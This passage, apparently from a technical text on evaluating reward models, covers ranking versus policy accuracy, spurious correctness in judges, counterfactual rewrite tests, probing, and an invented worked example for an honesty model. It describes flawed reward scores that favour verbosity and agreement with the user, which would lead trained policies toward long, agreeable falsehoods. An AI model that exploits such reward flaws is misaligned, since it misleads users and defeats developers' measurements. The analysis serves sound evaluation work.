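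Accuracy can fail completely as a guide when the reward model steers a response token by token. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward models that learn the preferences of individual users. Most of their experiments used ARGS, the decoding method that adds a reward to the policy's own score for each candidate token. They first measured ordinary ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons. Then they measured what they call policy accuracy, which is how often the preferred response gets the higher total under the combined score that guides decoding:

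$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_t \big[\ln \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

On a dataset of summaries, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. This means that, of two methods picked at random, the one with the higher ranking accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy only 54% to 66% of the time. On a dataset of varied conversations, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.29.

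Rezk and colleagues also tested whether the policy wrote what the user would have written. They had it write titles for researchers' abstracts and scored each title from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the researcher's own. The table shows some of the results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The fourth column shows whether the titles improved according to the same reward model that steered the policy.

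| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy | Improved, by its own score | Overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 43.8 |
| One for all users | 85.0% | 67.2% | 99.9% | 45.5 |
| One for all users, averaging over tokens | 84.7% | 78.7% | 97.2% | 32.8 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 71.2% | 100% | 43.5 |
| LoRE, personalised | 65.6% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 45.5 |
| PReF, personalised | 51.5% | 67.1% | 54.8% | 45.3 |

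PReF ranked titles barely better than chance, yet steering with it worked about as well as steering with a model that was right 85% of the time. The small gain over using no reward model therefore probably came from the decoding procedure rather than from what the reward models had learned about users. The model with the highest policy accuracy produced by far the worst titles. By GenARM's own score, every one of its titles was an improvement, although they overlapped slightly less with the real titles than unsteered ones did. A developer should therefore never evaluate a policy with the same reward model that steered it.

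With policies of 3 billion parameters or more, showing the policy examples of the user's past choices worked better than any of the reward models. The experiments are limited because the reward models had half a billion parameters or fewer and because a good title can use different words from the real one. Most of these reward models also had to score unfinished text after being trained only on complete responses, but GenARM, which avoids that problem, did no better.

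These studies suggest that a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts results best when the model is used for a task similar to the benchmark. Best-of-N, like the benchmark, requires ranking complete responses. Training and token-level steering produce text unlike anything in the benchmark, so for these uses a high benchmark score is necessary but far from sufficient.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

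A reward model can also be right for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. *RightDiff* measured this in judges, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. For each pair of responses, a large language model listed the differences that should decide the comparison. A correct verdict counted as spurious if the judge's reasons didn't match that list.

After one judge was first trained to imitate good judgements, 11.5% of its verdicts were spuriously correct. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right verdict. Its accuracy rose by 1.2 points on the original RewardBench and fell by 1.7 on RM-Bench, while spurious correctness nearly doubled to 21.6%. When they also rewarded the judge for finding the listed differences, spurious correctness fell to 5.1% and accuracy rose on both benchmarks. A language model wrote the lists, so some of the "wrong"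 reasons may have been reasonable ones that the model missed.

An ordinary reward model gives no reasons that anyone could check. The alternative is to edit responses and see which edits change the score.

### Does the score respond to the principle?

To test for sensitivity to a principle, one takes a set of responses and writes two versions of each, one that follows the principle and one that breaks it. The sensitivity is the average difference between their scores:

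$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $y^{+}$ follows the principle $c$ and $y^{-}$ breaks it. Both answer the same prompt, so any offset the reward model adds for that prompt cancels.

*Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, a blog post, describes a simple version of this test. GPT-4o-mini criticised 200 responses that annotators had rejected in HH-RLHF and revised each one to fit a principle. The principles came from a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution for a language model. Two small reward models responded most to "The AI should have good qualities" and "The AI should tell the truth". The models had similar sensitivities, probably because the same developer had trained both on the same data.

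GPT-4o-mini's revisions generally raised the score, whichever principle it was applying. According to the post, assistants like GPT-4o-mini tend to write well-formatted text, which reward models score highly anyway. The author started with rejected responses to reduce this problem, but a higher score could still reflect better writing rather than closer adherence to the principle.

Rewriting responses in both directions helps to separate honesty from writing quality. If making a response more honest raises its score and making it less honest lowers it, better writing can't explain both changes. It also helps to check a sample of the rewrites, because a language model may refuse to write a dishonest version or may make it so crude that any reward model would mark it down. Small edits are the most informative. One of Liu and colleagues' wrong answers differs from the right one only in saying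 that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". An open reward model called URM scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47.

A score may not measure the quality it is named after. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has separate outputs for correctness and verbosity, and Liu and colleagues tested whether the correctness output separated right responses from wrong ones. It separated them clearly on safety, where the wrong responses were obviously harmful or refused needlessly, but on mathematics and code the scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

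### Does it ignore everything else?

The same method can test whether a score is unaffected by length, tone or formatting. One rewrites responses to change only that feature and checks that the average change in score is close to zero. This is called a counterfactual rewrite because it shows what the score would have been if only that feature had been different. When Liu and colleagues added a clause to the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat, URM's score rose from 4.47 to 4.66. In this example, adding the clause changed the score about 19 times as much as correcting the physics did.

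Rewrites often change more than intended. RM-Bench used GPT-4o to remove the formatting from each detailed response, with instructions not to alter the content. In the safety domain, the average length of the correct responses fell from 385 tokens to 172, far more than removing headings and bullet points would explain. A difference in score between the two versions could therefore come from the formatting, the length or lost content.

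*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting for a rewriter's unintended changes by rewriting the response twice. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a friendly tone affects an honesty score. A friendly response scores 2.0, and a neutral rewrite of it scores 2.3. Friendliness seems to lower the score by 0.3 points, but the rewriter may also have fixed some clumsy sentences. The tester therefore has the same language model make the neutral version friendly again, and this version scores 2.4. Comparing the two rewrites shows that friendliness adds 0.1 points, and this comparison is fair because both versions have had their clumsy sentences fixed.

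The correction works only if both rewrites have the same side effects. It can't recover facts that a shortened answer has lost, since a model asked to lengthen the answer again may invent new ones. Editing without a language model is safer where possible. Fein and colleagues, for example, added a fixed hedging phrase to otherwise identical answers.

To test for agreement with the user, the tester can leave the responses alone and add an opinion to the prompt, as Fein and colleagues did. Because each prompt may have its own offset, the tester needs two responses, one that agrees with the added opinion ($y_a$) and one that doesn't ($y_b$), and checks whether the gap between them changes:

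$$\big[r(x', y_a) - r(x', y_b)\big] - \big[r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the prompt with the opinion and $x$ is the prompt without it. For a reward model that measures only honesty, the result should be zero, since the opinion doesn't change how honest either response is.

An average score change close to zero is convincing only if the test is large enough to detect an effect. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average is accurate to within about 0.14 points with 200 edited responses, but only to within about 0.44 with 20. No set of edits can cover everything that might influence a score. A developer can show that length and tone don't matter and still miss that extra spaces between words raise the score.

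### Probing what a reward model represents

Another approach is to test which qualities a reward model represents internally. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench to do this for general reward models. Without changing the reward model, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict labels from the internal state that the model normally converts into a score. The six probes covered harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each was trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and tested on about 1,000 more. An easy version of the benchmark has two labels for each quality, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version has three.

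The best reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. A baseline reward model trained from the same language model on open preference data got 75.2% and 62.0%, only about five points lower. Reward models tended to be strong on some qualities and weak on others. RM-Mistral-7B got 74.5% on correctness, slightly more than the best model overall, but 67.3% on harmlessness, where the best model got 90.9%.

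Some of the averages are less impressive than they look. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on the easy complexity test, most likely because about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the probes predicted it every time. The harmlessness scores are more informative because they ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%.

Huo and colleagues report that MRMBench results correlate strongly with how well policies trained with PPO perform. They also used the reward model's internal states to judge how far to trust each score. For each quality, they grouped labelled responses by their internal states and measured how close a new response was to the centre of each group. If it is close to a centre, its score probably depends partly on that quality. Using this information during training raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, by 5.2 percentage points.

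A probe shows what a reward model represents, not what affects its score, so it can't establish that the score measures only the intended principle. The probe learns its own weights on the model's internal state, separate from the weights that produce the score. A perfect honesty reward model would probably still represent response length, as almost any language model does, but would give it no weight in the score. Probes are better at exposing failures. If a probe can barely distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, the score is unlikely to be a good measure of harmlessness.

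### An example: testing an honesty model

Suppose a developer has trained an honesty model that is right on 91% of held-out comparisons. The table shows invented results from 200 edits of each kind. Each average is accurate to within about 0.14 points. The last row uses the formula for agreement, so its numbers refer to the gap between two responses.

| Edit | What the score should do | Average change | How often it rose |
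|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a false claim with a true one | Rise | +1.6 | 95% |
| Hide a known fault | Fall | −1.4 | 8% |
| Add 100 words of accurate but unnecessary detail | Stay the same | +0.9 | 82% |
| Make the tone friendlier | Stay the same | +0.1 | 54% |
| Add bullet points | Stay the same | 0.0 | 50% |
| Add a user opinion that one response shares | Stay the same | +0.7 | 76% |

The model clearly responds to honesty, since the first two edits move the score a long way in the right direction. Tone and bullet points have no effect that 200 edits can detect. But the model also rewards length and agreement with the user, so it isn't a pure honesty model. The size of these effects matters more than their existence. Measuring them against the effect of a true claim also allows comparison between reward models that use different scales. Here, adding 100 unnecessary words raises the score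 more than half as much as replacing a false claim with a true one.

If the effects are additive, a false answer that agrees with the user and is 100 words longer will score the same as a short, true answer that doesn't agree, because 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. With 150 extra words, the false answer will score higher. The model can still be right on 91% of held-out comparisons if few of them compare a long, agreeable falsehood with a short correction. Training a policy on this score would reward such falsehoods, and best-of-N would pick them whenever they appeared. The developer could reasonably use the model to compare answers of similar length when the user hasn't expressed an opinion, but should fix both problems before using it for anything else.
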